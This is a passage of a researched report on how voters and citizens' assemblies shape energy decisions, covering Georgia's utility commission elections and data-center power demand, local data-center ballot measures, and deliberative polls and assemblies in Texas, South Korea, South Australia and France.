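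The effect was larger under commissioners appointed by legislatures than under elected ones, which is evidence against legislative appointment as a safeguard. But Heern told the Los Angeles Times that his biggest concern about elections might be that utilities can finance candidates. Leah Stokes, a political scientist who studies utility lobbying, sees a risk of capture under both systems. The evidence supports her, because appointment shifts the pressure to the politicians who choose the commissioners without necessarily reducing it.

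### Bans, disclosure and easier voting

Van Orden's results suggest that contribution limits help, since utilities gave more and won higher returns in states without limits than in states with them. But Arizona already banned companies from giving to candidates when Pinnacle West spent $10.7 million through other groups. A ban on direct contributions can't do much about money on that scale if independent spending stays legal.

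Disclosure had a mixed effect in Arizona. In 2016 Pinnacle West adopted a policy of publishing its political contributions, but it still gave $4.2 million that year to organizations active in the commission races. In 2018 it gave nothing to such organizations, but it spent more than $30 million opposing a renewable energy measure, according to Phoenix New Times. Subpoenas, a federal investigation and bad publicity may also have contributed to the change, so the policy can't be given sole credit. Disclosure is most useful before people vote, but for the 2014 race it came more than four years afterward.

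Documents that the company released in 2019 also showed that executives had planned smear campaigns, tried to feed questions to local reporters and examined the Facebook profile photos of their preferred candidates.

Cooperatives have had some success with simpler changes. Jackson Energy banned proxy votes soon after Wilson's defeat and adopted a pilot version of his loan plan in 2010. A newcomer beat a sitting director there in 2013. Kauai's cooperative in Hawaii lets members vote by phone, online or by mail, posts videos from every candidate and has an outside agency count the ballots. Its turnout averaged 31%, among the highest in the country, though small, remote cooperatives like this one tend to have higher turnout anyway. Members of Pedernales Electric Cooperative in Texas won access to meetings and records after a financial scandal forced out the board.

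### Where missing knowledge comes in

Voters' lack of knowledge partly explains both the influence of campaign money and low turnout. Advertising has more effect on voters who have never heard of the candidates, and many cooperative members don't realize that they own the utility or can vote. Jan TenBruggencate, who chaired Kauai's board, suggested that some members don't vote because they don't understand the utility business well enough to choose a candidate. Those who do vote are then more likely to have a stake in the outcome. A director who can't check a manager's figures has to trust the manager, and a captured board has little reason to hire someone who can check them.

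In other cases, more knowledge of electricity regulation would not have fixed the problem. A tenant in Phoenix could be an expert on power markets and still have no vote at SRP. PJM's members understand the grid extremely well, which helps them use PJM's voting rules to protect their own interests. Peevey already had technical knowledge from running a large utility when he talked privately with Edison.

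Removing the industry's influence would not have prevented every bad decision. The Northwest utilities that believed the inflated forecasts of the 1970s needed better forecasts, which a ban on campaign contributions would not have provided.

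## What happened when AI data centers became an issue in utility elections?

Georgia's voters gave Democrats a majority on the state's utility commission over two elections, in November 2025 and November 2026. High electricity bills dominated the first campaign, and the power supply for AI data centers had also become an issue by the second. The new majority doesn't take office until January 2027, so it hasn't decided anything yet.

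### What a commission controls

A privately owned utility normally needs its commission's approval, which Georgia calls certification, before it can charge customers for a new power plant. A commission that refuses certification limits how many data centers the utility can supply.

Commissions also set the terms on which large users buy electricity. A utility may need decades to recover the cost of a power plant, while a data center could close after a few years. Special rates for large users can therefore require long contracts, or minimum payments even when the customer uses little power. If a data center needs a new substation or power line, the commission decides whether the data center pays for it or all customers share the cost through the rate base. An elected utility board, such as the Salt River Project's in Arizona, makes these decisions for its own utility.

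These powers don't extend to what an AI model does or who may use it. According to the Georgia Public Service Commission's press release *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025), the commission doesn't approve the construction, location or operation of data centers. It regulates only the utility that supplies them. A commission could slow AI development by withholding electricity, but developers could look for power in another state.

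### Georgia's 2025 upsets

Georgia's five public service commissioners must each live in a particular district, but the whole state votes on every seat. A lawsuit over that system halted commission elections after 2020. During the halt, the commission approved six rate increases in three years. Together they added $43 a month to the average household's bill, according to Swartz (2026), in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*.

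When elections resumed in 2025, few people paid attention at first. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that just over 100,000 people, a little more than 1% of registered voters, voted in that July's Democratic primary runoff, which Peter Hubbard won.

On November 4, Hubbard and another Democrat, Alicia Johnson, each beat a sitting Republican with about 63% of the vote. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025) lists 1,581,077 ballots, about a fifth of registered voters. No Democrat had won a statewide race in Georgia by so much in more than 20 years, according to Fortune (2025).

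The commission seats were the only statewide offices on the ballot, so voters could judge the regulators separately from the rest of state government. Besley and Coate's theory predicts that regulators will side with consumers under these conditions. However, many cities held municipal elections on the same day, which probably raised turnout most in places where Democrats are strong.

### A vote before the winners took office

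In July 2025, Georgia Power asked to add 9,885 megawatts of supply, mostly from gas plants and batteries, in the largest expansion in its history. Data centers accounted for about 90% of the expected need, according to *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*, a statement from the environmental group NRDC. Cost estimates ranged from at least $15 billion, in WABE's *Commissioners approve Georgia Power expansion despite questions, protests* (2025), to as much as $60 billion.

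The commission's advocacy staff worried that Georgia Power might build expensive plants that nobody needed, because data centers hadn't signed contracts for all of the expected demand. NRDC reports that the staff first recommended approving only about 3,000 megawatts outright, with more to follow if data centers made firm commitments.

The commission planned to decide on December 19, 13 days before Hubbard and Johnson took office. Two environmental groups asked it to wait until January 20. Chairman Jason Shaw refused because the schedule was months old and the commission had already heard some of the testimony, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Shaw's concern about the testimony was reasonable, since commissioners have to rule on the evidence in the record. But his refusal also meant that two commissioners whom voters had just removed would help decide on plants that could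 run for 45 years.

On December 10 the staff reached an agreement with Georgia Power that accepted all 9,885 megawatts, and the commission approved it 5–0. In return, the company promised to cover the cost itself from 2029 to 2031 if too few data centers came. It also agreed to assign enough of the cost to large users in its next rate case to put "downward pressure" of at least $8.50 a month on a typical household's bill, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

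The $8.50 is a reduction from what a household's bill would otherwise have been, so bills could still rise. If a bill was going to rise from $170 to $200, it could rise to $191.50 and the company would have kept its promise.

In February 2026, environmental groups petitioned the commission to reconsider, arguing that Georgia Power's own modeling showed it didn't need all the new plants. The commissioners followed their staff's recommendation and rejected the petition 3–2, with the Republicans in the majority, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia regulators won't revisit approval of new power plants for data centers* (2026). Hubbard's motion to reject several gas units also failed. Experts had testified that one of them, at Plant McIntosh near Savannah, might be the most expensive gas unit ever proposed in the United States.

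Hubbard objected that Georgia Power's guarantee covered only three years, while some of the gas units would run for at least 45. If customers pay off a $1 billion plant evenly over 45 years, they still owe about $930 million after three. Commissioner Lauren McDonald answered that the commission could review the projects and potentially halt them.

As in the Northwest in the 1970s, the case depended on a forecast of demand. This time the staff had identified the weakness in the forecast, and the commissioners knew about it when they voted. The commissioners disagreed about whether the guarantee protected households well enough, and training in power engineering would probably not have settled that.

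### The OpenAI contract

Georgia Power announced in August 2026 that it would supply a new OpenAI data center in Savannah. The data center would need an estimated 3,200 megawatts, equal to almost a third of the expansion. The company said the deal would take $15 a month off a typical customer's bill but refused to give details, according to Tom Sanders in Newsweek's *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (2026). The public received a summary and a heavily redacted copy of the contract, without the energy prices or construction costs. Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator* (2026) described the contract as entirely redacted.

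Without those numbers, even an expert in utility finance could not have checked the $15 claim from outside. Outsiders who want to judge an unreleased AI model face the same lack of access.

### The November 2026 results

Two of the five seats were on the ballot in November 2026. Hubbard had won only a one-year term in 2025, so he had to run again, against Fitz Johnson, the Republican he had beaten. For the other seat, Democrat Shelia Edwards faced Republican Josh Tolbert. Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two races, which Swartz calls unprecedented. Pro-industry groups supported Tolbert with more than $3 million, while climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democrats.

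Voters heard competing claims about how data centers would affect their bills. Georgia Power said revenue from data centers would lower bills, while climate groups argued that gas pipelines and fossil fuel plants were raising them. Edwards campaigned on lower bills and more clean energy, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). In June, WABE's *Tolbert wins Republican nomination for Georgia Public Service Commission seat* (2026) described power bills and data centers as central issues in the campaign.

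Both Democrats won:

| Election | Winner | Share of vote | Votes cast in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Alicia Johnson | 62.7% | 1.56 million |
| November 2025 | Peter Hubbard | 62.9% | 1.56 million |
| November 2026 | Peter Hubbard | 56.4% | 4.15 million |
| November 2026 | Shelia Edwards | 55.3% | 4.16 million |

Democrats won every statewide contest in Georgia that day. Their candidates for governor and seven other state executive offices averaged 54.9% of the vote, ranging from 53.8% to 56%. Hubbard beat that average by about 1.5 points and Edwards by about half a point. Slightly more people voted for agriculture commissioner than in either utility race.

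The candidates' technical backgrounds don't seem to have mattered much. Hubbard has degrees in physics and mathematics. Edwards, a business owner and veteran of Atlanta's city government, beat an engineer and finished only about a point behind Hubbard.

Edwards won the seat that had belonged to Tricia Pridemore, who voted for the expansion in December and against reconsidering it in February. Pridemore ran unsuccessfully for Congress and now works for a company that builds data centers, according to Newsweek's Sanders. Her new job doesn't show that the prospect of working there affected her votes.

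### What the new majority can change

Hubbard plans to open an "affordability docket", a series of hearings on why energy prices are high and how customers could save money. The Democrats also want to examine Georgia Power's rate requests more closely. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas* reports that they are targeting the utility's new gas plants. Hubbard has warned that any effect on bills may take time.

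Undoing past approvals will be harder. 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026) reports that one commissioner acknowledged this after the election, particularly for the Vogtle nuclear plant. Vogtle's new reactors are already running, so the Georgia Public Service Commission can't avoid their cost by canceling them. It has more freedom over the gas plants. In December 2025 it said it would have "ample time to alter or reverse certification" if data centers didn't sign contracts. But large contracts such as OpenAI's make a lack of signed contracts less likely, and the longer construction continues, the more money will be lost if the commission cancels a plant.

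The next rate case may matter more. Georgia Power's base rates are frozen until the end of 2028, and the commission will then decide how much of the expansion's cost data centers pay. Hubbard and Edwards won six-year terms, so they should still be in office.

As of early December 2026, the elections had not reversed any decision on data centers. They had turned a unanimous commission into a divided one that still reached the same result. Georgia Power lowered bills in the summer before the election, after the freeze on base rates. It may have been responding to angry voters, but the timing alone doesn't prove that. It is too early to tell whether the new majority will make data centers pay more or build less.

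### Arizona and other states

Democrats Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill won two of the five seats on Arizona's all-Republican commission, leaving Republicans with a 3–2 majority, according to Heatmap News' *Democrats Just Regained a Say in Arizona’s Power Bills* (2026). Over the previous five years, bills had risen by 52% at Arizona Public Service and 10% at Tucson Electric Power. The outgoing commission had repealed the state's energy efficiency and renewable power standards.

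After the election, but before the winners took office, the old commission approved Tucson Electric Power's rate increase. Georgia's old commission had also made a major decision during this period the year before. A state could bar major approvals during this period, but a company with an urgent project would then have to wait.

The renewable energy slate won at the Salt River Project seven months before the Democratic wave in November, in an election without party labels. That wave therefore doesn't fully explain voters' interest in utilities, though tenants couldn't vote at the Salt River Project.

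Canary Media reported that nine of the ten states that elect utility commissioners had seats up for election. Before the election, Alabama's commission was all Republican, while Louisiana's had members of both parties. *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) found that these once-overlooked races drew millions of dollars in outside spending nationwide and that Democrats won some of them in Republican states.

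### Local votes on data centers

Many communities voted directly on data centers in November 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counted 41 local measures, and voters favored limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

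Five communities banned data centers completely, and voters approved 12 partial bans, some of which cover only large facilities. Three places in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voters' approval if it covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water a day. Senator Sanders wants a similar local power of approval in federal law.

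In these votes, voters exercised control over where data centers go, a power that utility commissions lack. Their main concerns were electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). A town can keep a data center out, but its residents can still use, or be harmed by, a model that runs elsewhere.

The 40 results don't measure national opinion, because more than half of the measures were in Ohio and many probably reached the ballot after a proposed data center had already angered residents. Nine were advisory. But voters also favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in 2026. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled further votes for December.

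### Data centers, bills or party?

Georgia's 2025 election is the best evidence that a prominent issue can revive a neglected way of holding officials accountable. After years of rate increases, voters removed two utility commissioners by huge margins, with no governor or senator on the ballot. Data centers played a smaller role at that point, since observers mostly described the vote as a referendum on power bills.

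Supporters of stricter rules on data centers see the 2026 election results as a clear message from voters about AI infrastructure. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reported that Democrats who campaigned on reining in data centers swept races for Congress and governor. In *2026 Election Outcomes, Clean Energy & Data Centers*, Carnevale points to Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who proposed a pause on new data centers and beat an opponent who was against one. Carnevale writes for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, one of the groups that had asked Georgia's commission to delay its vote.

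The vote shares give this argument little support. Bottoms won 54.3%, slightly less than the average for the other Democrats seeking state executive offices, so the proposed pause gave her no visible advantage over them. *Energy and Water Issues Propel Democrats to Victory in Arizona* (Myskow, 2026) reports that Democrats won full control of the state government for the first time in 60 years, so the two commission seats may have been part of that wider victory. Even Pomerantz, who leads a utility watchdog group and thinks anger over bills was a major factor, accepts in *These governors won the ratepayer revolt election. They ran on utility accountability* (2026) that the election was about far bigger issues.

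Party therefore seems to explain most of the 2026 commission results in Georgia, while electricity bills are the best explanation for 2025. A stronger test would compare commission candidates with their party's other candidates in all nine states, to see whether the gap was larger where data centers were expanding. The local measures are better evidence that people object to data centers themselves, because voters weren't choosing between parties.

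None of these votes was about which AI models companies should release. If data centers lower household bills, as Georgia Power promises, voters may stop paying attention to the commission again, no matter how dangerous or useful the models running in those centers turn out to be.

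## What have citizens' assemblies on energy decided, and did governments act on it?

Officials in Texas and South Korea largely followed the results of well-known public deliberations on energy. South Australia dropped a plan that a citizens' jury had rejected, and France enacted only part of what its assembly proposed. Unlike Georgia's elected commissioners, these groups had no legal power of their own.

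### How an assembly works

The government or other body that commissions an assembly sets its question, timetable and budget. Organizers then invite thousands of people at random and draw the members by lot from those who accept, using quotas so that the group resembles the population.

*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin. Its quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, as well as 64 to 70 people without a college degree. A computer program looks for groups that meet every quota and picks one at random, in a way that treats the volunteers as fairly as possible.

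Quotas can correct only for traits that organizers measure. Someone who spends three weekends discussing nuclear waste probably cares more about it than a neighbor of the same age, sex and education who ignored the invitation. Organizers can reduce this problem by setting a quota for opinions on the question, but few people have firm opinions on most energy questions.

Members also drop out, sometimes on the first morning. In data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout among young people, racial minorities, indigenous people and those with the least education. If the Wisconsin panel started with 66 people without a degree and ten of them dropped out, it would have 56, eight below its minimum. By then it would be too late to recruit replacements, so organizers choose alternates in advance. Some select a whole second panel, and others invite extra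 people from groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then choose the alternates most likely to restore the quotas. On data from real assemblies, this kept the panel more representative than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates.

Assembly members spend the first sessions learning. They read briefing papers, hear and question speakers with different views, and discuss the subject in small groups, usually with a moderator who keeps a few people from doing all the talking. They then draft recommendations, sometimes with help from lawyers, and vote on them. The report goes to the government, which should reply to each recommendation and give reasons for the ones it rejects. The replies vary greatly in quality, because usually no law requires the government to accept the recommendations.

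DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* notes that some places call these bodies citizens' juries, panels or councils. Whether members write a joint recommendation matters more than the name.

In a deliberative poll, organizers invite people they have already interviewed, and at the end each participant answers the same questions again alone, without having to agree with anyone. Organizers can then measure how opinion changed, which is hard to do from an assembly's report. But participants can choose only among the answers on the questionnaire, while an assembly can propose an option that the government left out.

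### Texas: eight polls and a planning duty

In the 1990s, Texas electric utilities had to file plans for meeting customers' future needs, and the state's utility commission required them to consider customers' preferences. That was difficult because most customers had never thought about the subject. The companies had tried focus groups, which were small and unrepresentative, and public meetings, which mainly attracted people with a lot at stake. Eight utilities then held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, according to *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999).

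Each poll brought together 170 to 232 customers, most of them for about two days. Committees that included consumer groups, environmentalists, the oil industry and large industrial users agreed on the briefing papers. Participants alternated between groups of 12 to 20 people and larger sessions where they questioned experts.

Few of the people the organizers tried to reach took part. For the first poll, in Corpus Christi, interviewers tried to contact 3,039 people and interviewed 1,246. Of those, 216 attended, about 7% of the 3,039, even though the utility paid them. Across the eight polls, participants differed significantly from the interviewees who stayed home on only 6% of policy questions, roughly what chance would produce. This is reassuring, but the comparison leaves out people who refused the first interview.

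The polls asked which source of power the company should pursue first. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that in Corpus Christi, the share choosing renewable energy fell from 67% to 16%, while the share choosing efficiency (measures that reduce the need for power) rose from 11% to 46%. Lehr and colleagues watched more than 100 small-group discussions and concluded that customers had realized that renewables couldn't yet meet all of a utility's needs and that efficiency was cheap. Participants hadn't turned against wind and solar power. Across all eight polls, the share willing to pay something extra for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, though many offered only a small amount.

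The utilities had to consider these answers but didn't have to follow them. They still had good reason to take the answers seriously, because utility commissioners sat on the expert panels at most of the meetings and would later review the companies' plans. The plans that followed tended to include renewable energy, with all customers sharing the cost, so the companies lost little by agreeing.

One utility later faced a challenge to a new wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to each customer's monthly bill. More than a year after its poll, the utility asked the participants again, and they still found the cost acceptable.

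In 1999 the Texas legislature opened the retail electricity market to competition and required sellers to get about 3% of their power from renewable sources by 2009. The state later dropped the planning requirement that had led to the polls, but the preference for renewables was already in the law. Between the polls and 2003, Texas added more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity.

It's hard to say how much of this the polls caused. Luskin and colleagues wrote that companies had made large wind investments as a direct result of them. *What Texans want from their electric utility*, a conference paper, also credits customers' views more than any other factor. Lehr and colleagues are more careful. They point to the state's strong winds and improving technology, and say it would be disingenuous to give the polls sole credit. *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* (McGrath,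 2020) adds that ranchers and oil producers saw that they could make money from wind. Several of these authors had a stake in the method. James Fishkin invented deliberative polling, and fees from its trademark supported his research center. Ronald Lehr helped organize the Texas sessions.

The polls probably helped indirectly. They led utilities to request bids for renewable projects, and the bids were competitive with fossil fuel plants. Legislators could then require renewable energy without expecting it to cost much, and Lehr and colleagues report that this part of the 1999 law caused little controversy. The polls also seem to have influenced Pat Wood, who led the utility commission. The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) describes them as the source of his "renewable-energy epiphany."

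### South Korea: a president promises to comply

President Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 after pledging to stop construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. The project was already 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. Faced with objections, Moon turned the decision over to a deliberative poll. According to *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021), he said in advance that he would accept its result unconditionally.

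A committee of nine people with no declared position on nuclear power ran the process. It surveyed about 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. It drew 500 participants from these volunteers, balanced for sex, age and existing opinion on the reactors. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, reports that 471 completed the process. They had 33 days to study written material and online lectures, and met for a final three-day forum in October.

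The main question was whether to resume construction. In the committee's first survey, 36.6% wanted to resume, 27.6% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. When the committee asked participants for a final choice after the forum, 59.5% chose to resume and 40.5% to stop. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) shows that much of the movement came late, with about 130 participants undecided just before the forum and only about 13 afterward.

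Moon accepted the result within days, although it went against his pledge. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reported that he asked supporters of the pledge to accept the result too. The reactor company had expected the three-month halt in construction to cost about $88 million.

This is the clearest case of a government complying with a result it had said it didn't want. Some activists interviewed by Huang and colleagues, however, thought Moon had used the poll to escape blame for dropping an expensive promise. The government alone decided what the poll would cover. It excluded two other reactors more than 90% complete, and it refused requests to give more weight to young people and to residents near nuclear plants. Participants complained about the lack of time for discussion. Each small-group session lasted 60 minutes for nine or ten people, so equal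 turns would have given each person six to seven minutes.

The poll also asked about the future of nuclear power, and 53.2% of participants wanted the country to rely on it less and only 9.7% wanted to expand it. Two days after Moon announced that construction would resume, the government published a plan to reduce the number of reactors. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, reversed the phase-out after taking office in 2022. The decision to finish two particular reactors was much harder to undo than a national policy direction.

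An earlier Korean attempt suggests that Moon's promise mattered to the participants as well as to the outcome. Between 2013 and 2015, a similar committee used similar methods to consider what to do with nuclear waste, but reached no conclusions on the main issues. Shin and Lee (2021), in *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, argue that people take part more effectively when they expect the government to accept the result. But they also found that the nuclear waste issue differed in sensitivity from the 2017 one, and that the 2017 committee had learned from the earlier one, so the promise can't explain the whole difference.

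### South Australia: a "no" without a promise

In 2016 a royal commission, an official inquiry, recommended that South Australia consider earning money by storing other countries' high-level nuclear waste. The state government first had a citizens' jury of 50 people pick out the issues the public needed to discuss, then held more than 200 public sessions. A larger jury then considered under what conditions, if any, the state should take foreign nuclear waste.

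About 350 people met for six days over three weekends in October and November 2016 and heard more than 100 witnesses, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Two-thirds of them concluded that the state shouldn't pursue the waste disposal proposal under any circumstances. No comparable figure exists for their opinions beforehand, so the vote doesn't show how many changed their minds.

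The jurors doubted the plan's economics and safety, and objected that Aboriginal people had not consented to it. They also didn't trust the government to build, run and regulate the site properly, as SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* reported. That distrust was partly a judgment about regulatory capture and competence, so a better briefing on geology would not have resolved it.

World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, published while the jury was still meeting, complained that the supposedly random selection gave extra weight to people who had opted in. The outlet belongs to the nuclear industry's trade association, which had an interest in the result, but the complaint is reasonable. It also applies to some degree to every assembly, since all of them draw their members from volunteers.

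The premier, Jay Weatherill, had not promised to follow the jury. After it reported, he said the government had to consider all views in the community, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). He then proposed a referendum. By that time the opposition Liberal Party had come out against the plan. The government didn't have the votes in the upper house to hold a referendum, according to *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?*, an article republished on linksunten. In 2017 Weatherill said his party would not take the plan any further.

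The outcome therefore matched the jury's recommendation, although the government had no obligation to follow it. The jury may have given the opposition a reason to withdraw its support, or the opposition may have already been looking for one. Either way, the plan no longer had the political support it needed, so the jury's rejection could take effect without anyone having to implement it.

### France: 149 proposals and a promise to pass them on

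President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which began in 2018 over a rise in fuel taxes. The convention considered the very broad question of how France could cut its emissions by at least 40% in a socially just way. Organizers recruited the 150 members by calling randomly generated telephone numbers, with quotas for sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of area.

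The members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. They worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Lawyers helped them put their ideas into legal language. In the final vote they approved 149 proposals and rejected one, a 28-hour working week. Opinion before and after cannot be summarized in a single pair of figures because there were so many separate proposals.

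Macron had promised to send the proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. This was a much weaker promise than Moon's, because ministers still had to write any bill and Macron had not promised that it would pass. In June 2020 he accepted 146 of the proposals and rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Parliament passed the resulting Climate and Resilience Act in July 2021, after the government and legislators had weakened or left out many of the measures. Macron also backed a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

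When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account.

### How many French proposals became law?

Estimates vary widely because many proposals became law in a different form. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where the train takes less than four hours. The law covers only routes where it takes less than two and a half hours, which excludes several of the busiest. The members also wanted a tax on cars weighing more than 1,400 kilograms, but the government introduced one that started at 1,800. They wanted to require owners to renovate inefficient homes by 2040, but the law gradually bans landlords from renting out the worst ones.

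Whether all three count as failures or successes depends on whether proposals had to be adopted as written or any related measure is enough. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up about 10% of the proposals unchanged. Ministers, who also counted partial adoption and measures still in progress, claimed a far higher share.

If a government adopts 15 of 149 proposals as written and 60 in a weaker form, and rejects the other 74, it can truthfully report acting on half of them. Critics who count only the proposals adopted as written can accurately put the figure at 10%.

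Both counts treat every proposal as equal, although a duty to renovate millions of homes would cut emissions far more than a rule on advertising. A better measure would estimate how much of the expected cut in emissions the government's measures would still deliver, but that requires a forecast for each proposal, and experts would disagree about those too. The counts may also credit the assembly with measures the government was already planning. A count taken in 2021 would miss anything France adopted or abandoned later.

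### How often do governments follow energy assemblies?

There is no reliable figure for how often governments act on the recommendations of energy and climate assemblies. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counted 733 deliberative processes on all subjects up to October 2023, according to DemocracyNext, but researchers have followed up few of those on energy in any detail. *Democratizing Power Transmission* (Luengo 2025), a law article that argues for more public deliberation in planning power lines, acknowledges that legal research on energy has too few case studies of practical outcomes.

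Even with more case studies, an average adoption rate would be hard to interpret. It would combine an assembly that made one recommendation with one that made 149, and somebody would have to decide how to count the weakened recommendations. Governments and organizers are also more likely to publicize the cases that went well.

People may expect much more of governments than governments promise. In a 2021 survey cited by DemocracyNext, majorities in France, Germany, Britain and Italy (55% to 71%) thought governments should be obliged to carry out assemblies' recommendations. No government in the four energy cases was legally obliged to do so.

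### Narrow questions and promises made in advance

The four cases differ in what tied the result to a decision and in who still had to act:

| Case | What tied the result to a decision | Who had to act next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1996–98 | Utilities' duty to consider customers' preferences | Utilities, with the commission's approval | Plans included more renewable energy |
| South Korea, 2017 | President's promise to accept the result | The president | Construction resumed |
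| South Australia, 2016 | Nothing | Nobody, because the jury said no | Government dropped the plan |
| France, 2019–20 | President's promise to pass proposals on | Ministers and parliament, on dozens of measures | Partly enacted, often in weaker form |

The comparison between South Korea and France suggests that assemblies should be asked a narrow question, and that the decision-maker should promise beforehand to accept the answer. A narrow question also makes it easier to tell whether the promise was kept. Everyone could see whether Moon had restarted construction, but people still disagree about whether Macron kept his word.

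But four cases can't establish that rule. South Korea had both the narrower question and the firmer promise, so the comparison can't separate their effects. South Australia's question was fairly narrow and came with no promise, yet the result prevailed. Texas had a duty to consult, a fairly broad question and good results, but cheap wind power may partly explain those results. These are also among the best-known examples, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens.

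A promise to comply may also be a sign that a government can accept either answer. Moon might not have made his if stopping the reactors had been essential to him, and in that case we would overestimate the promise's effect. A powerful industry also wanted the reactors finished. A harder test would be a government that promised to comply and then received an answer that was expensive for such an industry.

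Other polls and votes in East Asia had limited effect on nuclear policy. In Japan, support for abandoning nuclear power rose significantly during a government deliberative poll in 2012, according to Matsui (2020). The governing party lost power that December, and the next government kept nuclear power. In Taiwan, voters passed a binding referendum in 2018 that repealed a legal deadline for closing the country's nuclear plants. The deadline lost its legal effect three days later, but Huang and colleagues report that the government continued with the closures. Its officials argued that voters had removed only the timetable.

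The effect of officials doing nothing may matter as much as any promise they make. Inaction gave South Australia's jury the result it wanted, because the state couldn't store foreign waste without further political decisions. The French assembly's proposals each needed ministers and legislators to act, so inaction blocked them. A developer in the United States can release a frontier AI model without anyone's approval, so a jury's "no" to a release would also need further action to take effect, unless the developer had agreed beforehand to wait for the answer or a law required it to.

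## Can randomly chosen citizens learn enough to judge a technical question?

Members of citizens' assemblies on energy and climate learn about the subject. But researchers have mostly measured whether members know basic facts and how much they think they know, and neither measure shows that a member could test an expert's claim.

### What members learn

The most detailed evidence comes from Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people over six weekends between January and May 2020. Six committees of the House of Commons asked it how Britain should reach net zero by 2050, meaning that the country would add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes. Elstub, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK*, found that 59% of the members they could compare rated their knowledge of climate change higher at the end than at the start. Elstub, Carrick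 and Allan, in *After Climate Assembly UK*, followed members for more than two years afterward:

| Self-rated knowledge | Start | After weekend 3 | End | April 2021 | Sept. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing or only a little | 48% | 12% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| A fair amount | 42% | 30% | 51% | 37% | 39% |
| A lot or a great deal | 10% | 59% | 44% | 60% | 56% |

The top group shrank during the last weekends, when members turned to electricity generation and ways of removing greenhouse gases. These subjects were probably harder, and members may have realized how much they still didn't know. The figures for 2022 may be a little too favorable because only 62 people answered. According to the *Annexes* from Involve, which ran the assembly, 39% of them had a degree or similar qualification, compared with 30% of all members.

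Members also answered four true-or-false questions, such as whether climate change makes heavy downpours less frequent. The share of correct answers rose between the first and last surveys. But guessing would get about half of them right, and the evaluators took all four from material presented in the first weekend. A member could answer all four correctly and still be unable to tell whether a company had underestimated the cost of a power plant.

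An American deliberative poll in 2021 had a control group, which makes it easier to separate learning from the effects of news events. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* compares 962 people who discussed climate and energy online with 661 who only answered the surveys. Agreement with factual statements about climate change rose among the participants but not in the control group. *America in One Room*, an article about the poll, reports that the share of participants who thought people were causing climate change rose from 65.6% before the event to 76.5% afterward. Among Republicans, it rose from 35% to 54%.

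Taking part in a national climate assembly can increase people's knowledge, according to CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review of research on these assemblies. What people learn through deliberation also seems to last at least a few months. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that participants in a Danish deliberative poll on adopting the euro had kept their new knowledge when surveyed again three months later.

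### Who learns least

The largest study of unequal learning, *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025), tested what voters learned from reading a citizens' panel's conclusions, not what the panel's members learned. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 voters study a ballot measure for four or five days and write a one-page guide for everyone else. The study pooled 13 experiments on such guides, with 10,872 voters in five states. Researchers randomly chose who saw a guide, then asked everyone true-or-false questions about the measure.

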